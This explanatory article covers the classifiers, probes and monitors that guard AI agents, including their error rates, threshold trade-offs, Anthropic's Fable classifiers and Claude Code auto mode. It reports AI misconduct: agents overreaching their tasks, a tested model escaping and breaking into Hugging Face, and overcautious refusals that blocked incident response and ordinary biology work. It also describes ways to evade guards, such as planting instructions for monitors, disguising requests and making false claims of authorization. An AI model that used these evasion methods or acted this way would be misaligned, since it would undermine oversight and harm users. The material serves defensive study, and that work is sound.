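# Protecting the classifiers and monitors that guard AI agents: redundancy, cross-checking and concealment under attack

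## What guards an AI agent and how a guard can be misled

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, such as by opening files, filling in web forms or sending messages. NIST, the US standards agency, says in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) that such systems may run with little or no human oversight. A wrong action is often harder to undo than a wrong sentence, so developers use other models to check the agent's inputs, its outputs and what it does in between. A guard is any such classifier or monitor that can flag, block or reroute what it checks.

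Guards make errors, some of them because a person has worked out how to cause them. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body of the British government, tests the safeguards of leading models. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government's announcement of the institute's first trends report, its testers could still bypass every system in some way. However, the time they needed to find a general method against a model rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

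### One task, from request to sent file

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that reads the company's mail and shared files and can send files to anyone. An employee in purchasing asks the assistant to find the signed contract with a supplier and send it to the outside lawyer reviewing it. Google's Gemini similarly works on users' mail, documents and calendars, and Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes the protections around it.

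Before the agent does anything, an input classifier checks the text of the employee's request for things the assistant should not help with. The request looks harmless, but whether it is depends on facts outside the text, such as who is asking, for what purpose and with what authority. A guard that takes those facts into account is a context classifier. A routine request to send a signed contract to the company's lawyer may differ only in the address from one that would leak the contract to a competitor.

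The agent now searches the mailbox and opens several messages, some from strangers. Developers therefore screen what an agent reads as well as what its user types. In Google's design, classifiers trained on a catalogue of known attacks look for malicious instructions in mail and files. Depending on what they find, the system withholds the answer, answers from the remaining material or lets everything through. Google tells users on its help pages that a response may leave out some of their content for this reason. Google also uses fixed rules alongside the classifiers. For example, Gemini does not load images from external addresses, which closes one known route for leaking data.

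While the model processes the messages, a probe can read its internal activations, the numbers that the network computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the simplest form, a linear probe, which estimates the probability of harm at token *t* as

p = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

where ψₜ is the list of activations at that token, W a list of learned weights, b a learned constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the extra cost is close to nothing. One freak token can push such a probe over the line, which is why Cunningham and colleagues average its raw scores over a window of neighbouring tokens during training. Their guards, built at Anthropic, look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a long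 way from supplier contracts, but a probe for leaked files would use the same arithmetic.

Probes quickly came into everyday use. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of that January's research, noted that leading developers had deployed them, but only against misuse by people. By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed activation probes as the bottom layer of the system the company uses to monitor its own agents. The layers above are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, after which people respond.

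Having found the contract, the agent proposes a tool call, which here is an instruction to the mail program to send the file to a given address. A monitor follows the agent's actions as it works and can examine this call before anything leaves the company. It can then block the call or refer the decision to a person. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now commonly use a language model as the monitor, and that it reviews the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an agent that operates a web browser from screenshots and asks the user before it sends an email or completes a purchase. In a test on 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. On mail sites, it also pauses whenever the user stops watching.

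The output classifier runs last and checks the assistant's reply to the employee. It provides much of a chatbot's protection, because any harm lies in the answer. But an agent may already have done harm through a tool call, and its reply ("I have sent the contract") looks the same whether the file went to the lawyer or to a thief.

### From a score to a decision

Most of these guards produce a score, and someone has to set the threshold above which a case is blocked. A miss is a harmful case that scores below the threshold and gets through, and a false alarm is a harmless case that scores above it and gets blocked. For example, the mail assistant's guard might give 0.60 to a legitimate request to send payroll data to the company's accountant, and 0.55 to an attempt to steal the same data. Any threshold low enough to stop the theft would also block the legitimate request. As long as the scores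 of harmful and harmless cases overlap, lowering the threshold to reduce misses causes more false alarms.

OpenAI published counts for one such guard, a monitor that checks Operator's screen for planted instructions and pauses the agent when it flags any.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 76 | 1 (miss) | 77 |
| Harmless screens | 46 (false alarms) | 13,658 | 13,704 |

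The monitor missed one of the 77 attacks (1.3%) and raised a false alarm on 0.34% of the harmless screens. The missed attack was a borderline case, and the agent did not fall for it. These are good figures, but one miss in 77 would be unsurprising even if the true miss rate were 5%, and the attacks all came from OpenAI's own testing sessions.

Roughly one case in 180 in the table is an attack, but attacks are presumably much rarer in an ordinary mailbox, so a larger share of the flags there would be false alarms. If one screen in 10,000 carried an attack, a million screens would contain 100 attacks. At the rates in the table, the monitor would catch about 99 of them and also flag some 3,400 harmless screens, so only about one flag in 35 would be genuine. (OpenAI puts the share of genuine flags at 90%, but the pooled counts give 62%, presumably because OpenAI's figure is based on a different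 mix of cases.) People who review the flags or put up with the pauses will notice the false alarms long before they notice a missed attack.

Perhaps for this reason, developers often fix the tolerable rate of false alarms first and then see how many attacks get through. For some comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that the guard would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. An earlier generation of their system had refused 0.38% of real traffic, which they say limited its use. The newest flagged 0.05%, which is 500 interruptions per million requests instead of 3,800. It also resisted human attackers better than the other systems they tested. Changing a threshold could not have achieved both improvements, because it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. To reduce both, a developer needs a guard that is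 better at distinguishing attacks from harmless requests.

OpenAI tuned Operator's model to refuse readily. On a difficult set of harmful requests, it behaved safely 92% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, the company's general model of the period. But on a standard test of needless refusals, it avoided them only 55% of the time, against 90% for GPT-4o. A more cautious model would be expected to refuse more harmless requests, though these two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of caution.

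The harm from a false alarm depends on what the flag triggers. If a flag only makes the mail assistant ask "Send this file to an outside address?", the company can set a much lower threshold than if it makes the assistant refuse. Cunningham and colleagues apply this by having a guard that needs little compute pass about a tenth of all traffic to a stronger one for a second look. That rate would be far too high if every flag led to a refusal.

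### A classifier with an opponent

A guard's error rate in a test carries over to real use if the inputs in use resemble those in the test. Accidents usually do, but an attacker chooses his inputs after the guard is built and looks for ones it misses. Once he finds one, he can reuse it until somebody notices, so he can succeed more than once in 100 tries even if the guard's measured miss rate is 1%.

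Researchers met this problem in spam filtering. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the study of attacks on machine learning to 2004, though many later papers date it to 2014. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam message could fool a simple filter while leaving the message readable. Spammers were doing much the same in practice, and in 2005 they began to put their text inside pictures, which text-only filters could not read. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then made the pictures harder to read, and defenders trained new classifiers on visual features. Image spam declined after that, though spammers kept inventing other tricks.

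In 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep networks, then an impressive new method for image recognition, could misclassify a picture after changes too slight for a person to see. Such inputs became known as adversarial examples and drew far more researchers into the subject. The networks were much more accurate than the old spam filters, but an opponent could still fool them. Biggio and Roli warn that the more accurate of two classifiers may be the weaker one under attack, so a developer who compares guards only on ordinary data can pick the wrong one.

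In a small modern example, OpenAI's testers came up with new attacks on its monitor during one session, and within a day the company had updated the monitor and raised the share it caught from 79% to 99%. Before the update, this monitor, the one behind the table above, had been missing about one attack in five. How testers produce their attacks matters as much. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on the method.

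Attackers can have goals other than evading detection. Biggio and Roli distinguish three kinds of attack: those that get something past a classifier, those that make the system useless to its legitimate users, and those that extract private information about the system or its data. For example, an attacker who gets the mail assistant's guards to flag every message from a certain supplier does damage through false alarms alone.

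### Where the trouble comes from

OpenAI sorted Operator's risks by who might work against the intended use: the user, the website or the model itself. The mail assistant has the same three sources of risk, with incoming mail in place of the website. They differ in what they can access and change, and a guard well placed against one may never encounter another.

A user who misuses the agent might be an employee who wants to take the client list to a new job. He sees the assistant's replies, including its refusals. He controls the wording of his request and any explanation he gives for it, and he can try again. He usually cannot change the developer's standing instructions to the model, but this depends on the product. When OpenAI opened Operator's model to outside developers in March 2025, it warned that their ability to edit those instructions increased the potential for jailbreaks, which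 are inputs that get a model or its guards to allow what they should refuse. The employee's company has one real advantage over him: it knows who he is and can keep a record of what he asked.

The third party is a stranger who sends the company an email. NIST calls it agent hijacking when an attacker inserts malicious instructions into data that an agent may take in, causing harmful actions that nobody using the agent intended. The more common term for the planted text is prompt injection. The stranger controls only his own message and usually sees no reply unless the agent sends him something, but he can buy the same product and practice on his own copy. The employee is innocent, so the input classifier correctly lets the honest request through. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 scenarios of this kind, and without protective measures the agent fell for 62% of them. Written warnings in its instructions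 lowered the rate to 47%, and the final version's rate was 23%. These rates overstate the everyday danger because OpenAI had picked scenarios that worked on older versions, but it added a separate monitor because of the remaining 23%. Google has since written that this is not the sort of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on".

The agent can also go beyond its instructions with no attacker involved, often by mistake. OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 typical tasks and counted 13 errors, eight of them easy to reverse. One of the other five was an email to the wrong recipient. If that email contained the supplier's contract, the error would be as bad as a theft. Some cases are more than mistakes. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident reported in August 2026, in which agents in a test of hacking skills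 took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, along with mistakes, among the things that monitoring should detect. An agent can see more than either human opponent, because it has direct access to the mail and the tools and may receive an error message when a guard blocks a call. It also chooses its own actions and writes the reasoning that a monitor may rely on. Taylor and colleagues tested new models and found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening.

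NIST's notice divides the threats slightly differently, adding models with deliberately placed backdoors and excluding people who use agents to carry out cyberattacks. For a company choosing guards, dividing them by user, third party and agent is more practical because it matches the places where a guard can be placed. An input classifier checks only what the user types, and a screen on incoming mail checks only what strangers send. The tool call that sends the contract to the wrong address looks the same whoever is behind it, so the monitor of tool calls is the only guard that has a chance against all three.

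### How a guard gets misled

A false claim about context can mislead a guard about anything it accepts without checking. The mail assistant can learn who is asking from the login, which the employee cannot easily change, but it often has to rely on what he says about why he wants the file. A false purpose is easy to invent, but honest employees state their purposes too, so a guard that ignored stated purposes would block a good deal of legitimate work.

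Disguised content is harmful material in a form the guard does not recognise. Testers working with Cunningham and colleagues got past an earlier generation of guards by scattering a harmful request through innocent material, and by obtaining answers whose meaning was clear only to someone who had also read the question. The guard on the output was not given the question, and the lesson drawn was to have one guard check both. Disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker, because it has to work through them too. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of very hard science questions correctly under normal conditions, and 32.3% and 49% under two such disguises. Cunningham and colleagues are only partly reassured, because the gap between the two disguised scores suggests to them that attackers can find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

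The monitor is now often a language model itself, so text can be addressed to it. It reads the agent's material to judge it, and an instruction planted there can reach the monitor as well as the agent. The instruction may come from a stranger or, in principle, from the agent, whose reasoning the monitor reads. A probe is less exposed to this attack because it takes a weighted sum of activations and doesn't follow instructions, although the wording of a text still shifts those activations.

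An attacker can learn something about where a guard's threshold lies from each input it accepts or refuses. Biggio and Roli describe how an attacker with enough of these answers can train an imitation of the classifier and practise on that. Against the earlier generation of Anthropic's guards, testers sent 695,000 queries and found 13 serious weaknesses, about one for every 53,000. An employee who tried that at work would stand out in the company's logs within the hour, but a stranger practising on his own copy would leave no trace there. A second guard lengthens the search only to the extent that it fails on different inputs from the first.

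Harm can also come from a sequence of steps that each look innocent. The assistant reads files, copies parts of them and emails summaries every day, so a monitor that judges one tool call at a time has no reason to stop any of these steps. A monitor that checks the whole sequence is more likely to detect the harm, but it has far more to read, and most long sequences in a company's mail are ordinary work.

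## Deciding what a context classifier must judge and where it draws the line

A context classifier has to judge facts that are often missing from the text it reads. For example, a company may hire penetration testers to check its security by breaking into its systems. The testers follow the same steps as real attackers, so both may ask an AI model for help in identical words. Anthropic writes that the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The request may mention neither, and if it does, the classifier has only the sender's word for it.

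In biology, a guard also has trouble distinguishing medical research from work on a weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of why. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

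A developer therefore has to decide which requests to block for everyone, which to allow for everyone, and what to do when the right answer depends on who is asking. Anthropic published its choices in some detail for Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking skills that it released to the public in June 2026.

### Four categories and a weaker model

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, says that a small group of cyber defenders got Mythos without the cybersecurity safeguards, while everyone else got Fable with classifiers on its inputs and outputs. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reported that Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by its own automated testers.

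The classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four categories. Two cover dual-use work, which can help both attackers and defenders. A vulnerability is a flaw that leaves software open to attack, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of one.

| Category | Examples | What the classifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, smuggling stolen data out of a network | Block |
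| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; a block is probably a false alarm |

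Even the prohibited category includes things that honest people do. For instance, defenders regularly practise evading detection software. Anthropic still blocks help with this because it judges that attackers gain far more from such help than defenders do.

Authorization matters most in the high-risk category, but Anthropic chose not to let Fable's classifiers judge it there. They judge only the kind of task, so they treat a penetration tester with a signed contract the same as one without.

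The line between allowed and blocked vulnerability finding is unusual because it depends on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic wanted Fable to find and fix flaws that many available models could already find, since this helps defenders more than attackers. It wanted to block the discovery of flaws that only the most skilled experts, or a model like Fable, would notice. But a classifier can't tell from the request how well hidden a flaw is, and often nobody knows until someone has found it. The line also has to move whenever a competitor releases a better model.

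When a classifier fires, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in Fable's place, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A programmer whose harmless question triggers the classifier still gets a competent answer, so Anthropic can tolerate more false alarms than if the classifier refused outright. The notice is fair to honest users, but it also lets an attacker know that he has triggered the classifier.

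Alfredo Hickman, head of security at Kai, objected in Enterprise Security Tech that rerouting requests to a weaker model makes the safeguard "a detection problem rather than a capability problem". Rerouting happens only when a classifier flags a request, and Fable can apply all its skills to any request the classifier misses. Anthropic has other layers behind the classifiers, including training the model to decline dangerous requests and searching past traffic for misuse.

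### Moving the line

Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it made this safety margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. A request now has to look "very clearly safe" to get through.

A hypothetical example illustrates the downside of a margin. Suppose 1,000 requests reach a classifier of this kind, 900 of them benign, 60 low-risk, 30 high-risk and 10 prohibited. The classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 and blocks those at or above the threshold. For now, blocking a benign or low-risk request counts as a false alarm, and letting through a high-risk or prohibited one counts as a miss.

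| Line at | Benign blocked | Low-risk blocked | All false alarms | High-risk let through | Prohibited let through | All misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 9 | 20 | 29 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.30 | 45 | 42 | 87 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.50 stops seven more dangerous requests and adds 21 false alarms, or three for each extra request stopped. Lowering it from 0.50 to 0.30 stops two more and adds 58 false alarms, or 29 for each. The second change makes sense if a single miss could be disastrous, but not if misses are easy to correct.

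A classifier can recognize high-risk requests almost perfectly and still block mostly legitimate users. Suppose testers under contract sent 27 of the 30 high-risk requests and criminals sent the other three. With the line at 0.30, the classifier blocks 29 of the 30, but at least 26 of those 29 come from testers, who have every right to ask. Judged by who sent the requests, about nine in ten of its blocks in this group are false alarms. Neither moving the line nor better training fixes this as long as the classifier sees only the text, because a tester and a criminal who send the same text get the same score.

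### How a margin limits the damage

Anthropic also expects the margin to blunt jailbreaks. Suppose, more neatly than in the table, that every dangerous request scores at least *h* when nobody has disguised it, and that the line stands at *t*. The width of the margin is then *h* − *t*. A disguise that lowers scores by *d* can get a dangerous request past the guard only if

d > h − t

With *h* at 0.50 and the line *t* at 0.30, the margin is 0.20. An attacker who finds a wording that lowers scores by 0.15 can bring a scan of public servers down from 0.40 to 0.25, and the guard lets it through. But he gains only help with something that ordinary tools already do, because the same wording brings the mildest dangerous requests down from 0.50 to 0.35, which is still above the line. If the line were at 0.50, every dangerous request that scored below 0.65 would get through with that wording.

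Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only requests in the margin or the ambiguous ones just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them. At the end of June, the company considered every reported jailbreak of Fable to be minor, including the one by Amazon researchers that had led the US government to restrict the model.

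The margin doesn't help once *d* exceeds its width, and nothing about how a classifier works keeps *d* small. As with adversarial examples in image recognition, a slight change to an input can change the score a lot, and an adaptive attacker searches for such changes.

The launch tests partly support both sides. One outside tester sent Fable single requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences. Anthropic reports that the model complied with none of them, even when the tester added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, so these techniques evidently did not move the scores far enough to get a request through. But Anthropic also reports that AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. A specialist with more time may well find a disguise that moves the score by more than the margin.

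### When a plain claim is enough

Attackers may not need anything so elaborate if a guard accepts their claims about the context. The best evidence on this comes from *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco. Coding assistants and similar programs log the user's prompts on the machine where they run. Talos had collected many of these logs from people it regarded as malicious, and read the prompts.

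It found that most of the time the attackers simply said they had permission, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. One of the most common claims was that they owned the equipment. Attackers also succeeded by describing an attack as a hacking contest or as part of a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. One fraudster had saved his claim of authorization in the model's long-term memory so that he didn't have to repeat it in each session.

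An operator was preparing to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses, with subject lines suggesting that the recipients had accounts with him. The model objected that they had never signed up and that the plan came close to phishing. He replied that the addresses belonged to former users of his own site. Based on that claim alone, the model reversed its assessment. It also offered an innocent explanation for the evidence against him, but the data contradicted that explanation. If the model had been giving scores, its score would have dropped from near the top of the scale to near the bottom, too far for any margin of tolerable width to absorb.

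The models in the Talos logs were assistants deciding whether to help, not Fable's classifiers, and an assistant that has spent an hour on someone's project may be easier to persuade than a separate classifier. Talos studied attackers careless enough to leave logs behind, and it doesn't report how often a claim of permission failed. Fable's rule for high-risk work should also hold up well against unsupported claims of permission, since the classifier is supposed to block a penetration test whatever the user says about his contract. The lesson applies to any guard that gives weight to such claims, like the mail assistant's guard when it accepts an employee's reason for wanting a file.

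Some models in the logs did better and asked for evidence, such as a link to the bug bounty scheme or a written description of the agreed work. That will stop a lazy attacker, but a link proves only that the scheme exists, and a model in a conversation cannot tell whether a written description is forged.

Cisco Talos often found it hard to decide whether someone was working for a client or had invented the client to get the model to help. One Portuguese-speaking operator kept test spreadsheets and had a report bearing a security company's name, which suggests real consulting work. But he also tried passwords on a server after acknowledging that it did not belong to his target. If experienced investigators can't tell from weeks of logs, a classifier that sees only one request has little chance.

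### Checking authority outside the text

The remedy is to take facts about authority from a source the requester cannot edit. In the mail assistant's case, the employee may say that the outside lawyer needs the contract. The company's records show which law firm handles that supplier and which addresses belong to it, so the assistant can look up the address and ignore the employee's explanation. Similarly, if a stranger's email claims that the finance director has approved a payment, the assistant can check the payment system for the approval.

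Model developers apply this idea to whole accounts. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program vets organisations that defend computer systems and then relaxes the safeguards for them. In August, the program covered only the company's weaker models, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). By November, organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for the strongest one, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced.

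OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its models with hacking skills only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions a less restricted service after a review that covers their biosafety and security controls.

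In the invented example, vetting would move the 27 contracted testers to a separate guard with a higher threshold. This would remove most of the false alarms in the high-risk group, and the general guard could stay as strict as before, so no criminal would find it easier to get through. Changing the general guard's threshold or improving its analysis of the text could not have achieved both.

A developer can also restrict what the user gets back. Anthropic argues that direct access to a model carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can then try to steer it. Its product Claude Security runs Mythos 5 over a customer's code, reports flaws and suggests repairs, which a person must approve. The customer cannot ask the model for an exploit. Because the task is fixed in advance, a guard has far less context to judge.

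Checks on accounts also have weaknesses. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users who hid their locations and what they were working on. One of them used an automatically generated account and connected through servers in the United States. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, so the account revealed little about who sent each one.

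A developer also can't check a fact that it never collected. In June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Even a sound identity check doesn't establish what a person is doing now. The operator who strayed onto someone else's server might have passed any vetting of his credentials. It is safer to limit permission to a list of particular systems and have a guard check each action against it. Cisco Talos found an apparently genuine bug hunter who had written such a list for his assistant, naming the hosts he was allowed to test and the domains he had to leave alone. If the owner of the systems supplied the list instead, a guard could enforce it without trusting the hunter.

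### What caution costs legitimate users

The margin in Fable's classifier affected biologists most. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including ordinary ones about symptoms and test results. Fewer than 5% of sessions were affected on average, but a user who asked mainly about biology would have got the weaker model nearly every time. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

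Anthropic released a revised classifier in August. Its staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution, the written rules that define what to block, describing harmless uses in much more detail. After consulting internal and external experts, they produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged dangerous and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, biology questions went to the weaker model about 85% less often than before.

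That figure counts only interruptions, not misses. Anthropic attributes the improvement to a classifier that recognises finer differences, but its diagram also shows the line moving towards the dangerous side. Without miss rates from before and after the change, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better judgement and how much from a smaller margin. Professional researchers benefited less. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for drug development.

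Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises users of its coding tool about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity classifiers. Part of the drop comes from a policy change, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Some requests that the old classifier was right to block under the old rules are now allowed, so the classifier could intervene less often without becoming more accurate. Penetration testers still get the weaker model unless they go through the verification program.

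Security professionals complain most about refusals in an emergency. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase for the time defenders lose when a model mistakes their work for an attack. In his main example, from July 2026, an OpenAI model that the company was testing with its guardrails removed escaped the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, and the model refused. The firm switched to GLM-5.2, a less restricted model that it could run itself, but the change delayed its response. Bianco doubts that most companies could have switched at all. He advises them to measure how often their models refuse and to keep a substitute ready.

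He adds that attackers don't face this penalty, because they can pick a model that doesn't refuse. In the Talos logs, a man who had failed to persuade one model switched to an uncensored one and got what he wanted. The argument is strong for tasks that freely available models do well. It is weaker for tasks where a restricted model is far ahead, which is where Anthropic tried to draw its original line within vulnerability finding.

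Anthropic also lists incident response and malware analysis as benign uses, so Fable's classifiers should in principle let a request like Hugging Face's through. But an investigator's questions are full of attack code and stolen passwords, the kind of text that a classifier with a wide margin is most likely to flag. A security team that expects to need such help would do well to apply for verified access in advance, because no one will vet it during a break-in.

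## Choosing what each guard is allowed to see

Anything a guard reads to judge the context can also sway its verdict. The monitor that checks the mail assistant's tool calls has to decide whether the contract may go to a particular address. It might decide better if it could read the whole email thread, because the outside lawyer may have written from a new address that morning. But the thread may also contain a message that a stranger wrote to make the transfer look routine. Similarly, the agent's written reasoning can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the task, or it can make a plausible case for a bad decision.

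A developer can limit this influence by withholding material. Let *u* be the user's messages, *a* the agent's tool calls, *r* its reasoning, and *o* everything its tools return, such as mail, files and web pages. A monitor that reads the whole record computes a verdict

f(u, a, r, o)

while one that reads only the first two computes

f(u, a)

Apart from chance variation, the second monitor gives the same verdict on any two sessions with the same *u* and *a*. So neither a stranger's email nor reasoning in which the agent admits to doing something wrong can change its verdict on a given tool call.

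Anthropic built a guard of the second kind for Claude Code, its programming agent, and published the design and its error rates. Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and that many stopped paying attention to what they were approving. Users could also turn the requests off, which is unsafe, or run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that must be reconfigured for each new capability. In auto mode, introduced in March 2026, classifiers handle the approvals instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in this mode, and an October update extended it to most other Claude apps.

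### How auto mode checks an action

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug, and the agent opens a web page about it. Before the page reaches the agent, a screen checks it for planted instructions, as it does for files, command output and responses from outside tools. If something looks like an attempt to divert the agent, the screen adds a warning to distrust the material and return to the user's request. The agent still gets the page, so a false alarm here does little harm.

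The agent then proposes an action. Tools that only read or search are on a fixed list and run without further checks. Edits inside the project folder also run without further checks because the user can review them in the project's change history. A separate classifier must approve each shell command, web request, use of an outside tool and change to files outside the project folder before it runs.

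Users' own settings could have undermined this arrangement. By June 2026, nearly half of the command-line version's active users had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking them, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Auto mode suspends the broad rules because they would let the commands most capable of doing damage bypass the classifier.

The classifier is a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version Anthropic described) that works in two stages. In the first stage, it answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. Anything it flags goes to a second stage, where the model sees the same material but reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions clear the first stage, so the slower check runs only on the few that don't.

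The classifier is instructed to judge what an action would really do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to judge the contents of the script, even if the command that starts it is harmless. More than twenty default rules list things to block, such as destroying data, sending internal data outside, switching off logs and skipping a review. The classifier then considers whether the user authorised the action. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised, so a request to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code) does not authorise deleting a batch of them from a shared server.

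When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block, so after a false alarm the agent usually needs only one more attempt. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes to the user, and if nobody is there to ask, the program stops.

### Why the classifier gets so little

The classifier receives the user's messages and the bare tool calls. Anthropic removes everything the agent writes to explain itself, including the descriptions it attaches to its calls, because a persuasive explanation could mislead the classifier. The agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. Anthropic also removes the tool results, where hostile text from outside enters the record.

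Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs those results. If a planted instruction leads the agent to send passwords to an unknown address, the call conflicts with the user's request whatever prompted it. But without the results, the classifier can't see where the agent got its information. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a job with a particular number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. Anthropic accepted this loss to get better protection against prompt injection.

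Withholding the agent's messages and the tool results also seems to have made the classifier more accurate. When Anthropic added them, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had overreached. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and contains less of the agent's own account of events. Another version, given the tool calls without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for either variant, and the test set is small, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

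Google similarly separated a guard from untrusted text when it let an agent act inside the Chrome browser. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. Google says the critic receives only metadata about the action and none of the unfiltered web content. According to Google Cloud, the critic was partly inspired by CaMeL, a Google DeepMind research project on prompt injection.

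The separation is never complete, because the agent both reads the hostile text and writes the tool calls. An attacker who diverts the agent can still affect what reaches the classifier, but only through the agent's actions, which have to look like something the user wanted. The screen on incoming material is meant to make diverting the agent harder. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, no planted instruction succeeded against its models in auto mode, though the testers had tuned those attacks to an older model.

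Delegation between agents creates another gap. When one agent hands part of a task to a second, its instruction replaces the user's message in the second agent's record, so the classifier would treat everything in the instruction as authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction at delegation, when the classifier can still compare it with what the user said. It also reviews all of the second agent's actions before the results go back, because something the second agent read may have diverted it.

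According to the unofficial guide claudefa.st, the classifier also receives CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for a project. If that is right, anyone who can edit the file can influence the guard, so a company should control changes to the file as tightly as changes to its security settings.

### What the classifier misses

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
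|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of overreach | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts at data theft | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If nearly all of the 10,000 ordinary calls were harmless, the first stage wrongly flagged about 850 of them, and the second stage cleared all but 40 of those. But it also cleared some actions that the first stage had correctly flagged: about five of the 52 cases of overreach and 39 of the 1,000 attempted thefts.

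Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from an agent that was trying to help and went too far. It corresponds to about nine misses, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The set is small because it includes only dangerous actions that the agent attempted in real sessions and that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. Overreach that nobody noticed is missing, and the classifier may do worse on it. The synthetic set is large enough for a precise figure, but real thefts may look different.

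In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. These errors arose from the user's own words, which the classifier has to read, so withholding more material would not have prevented them. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

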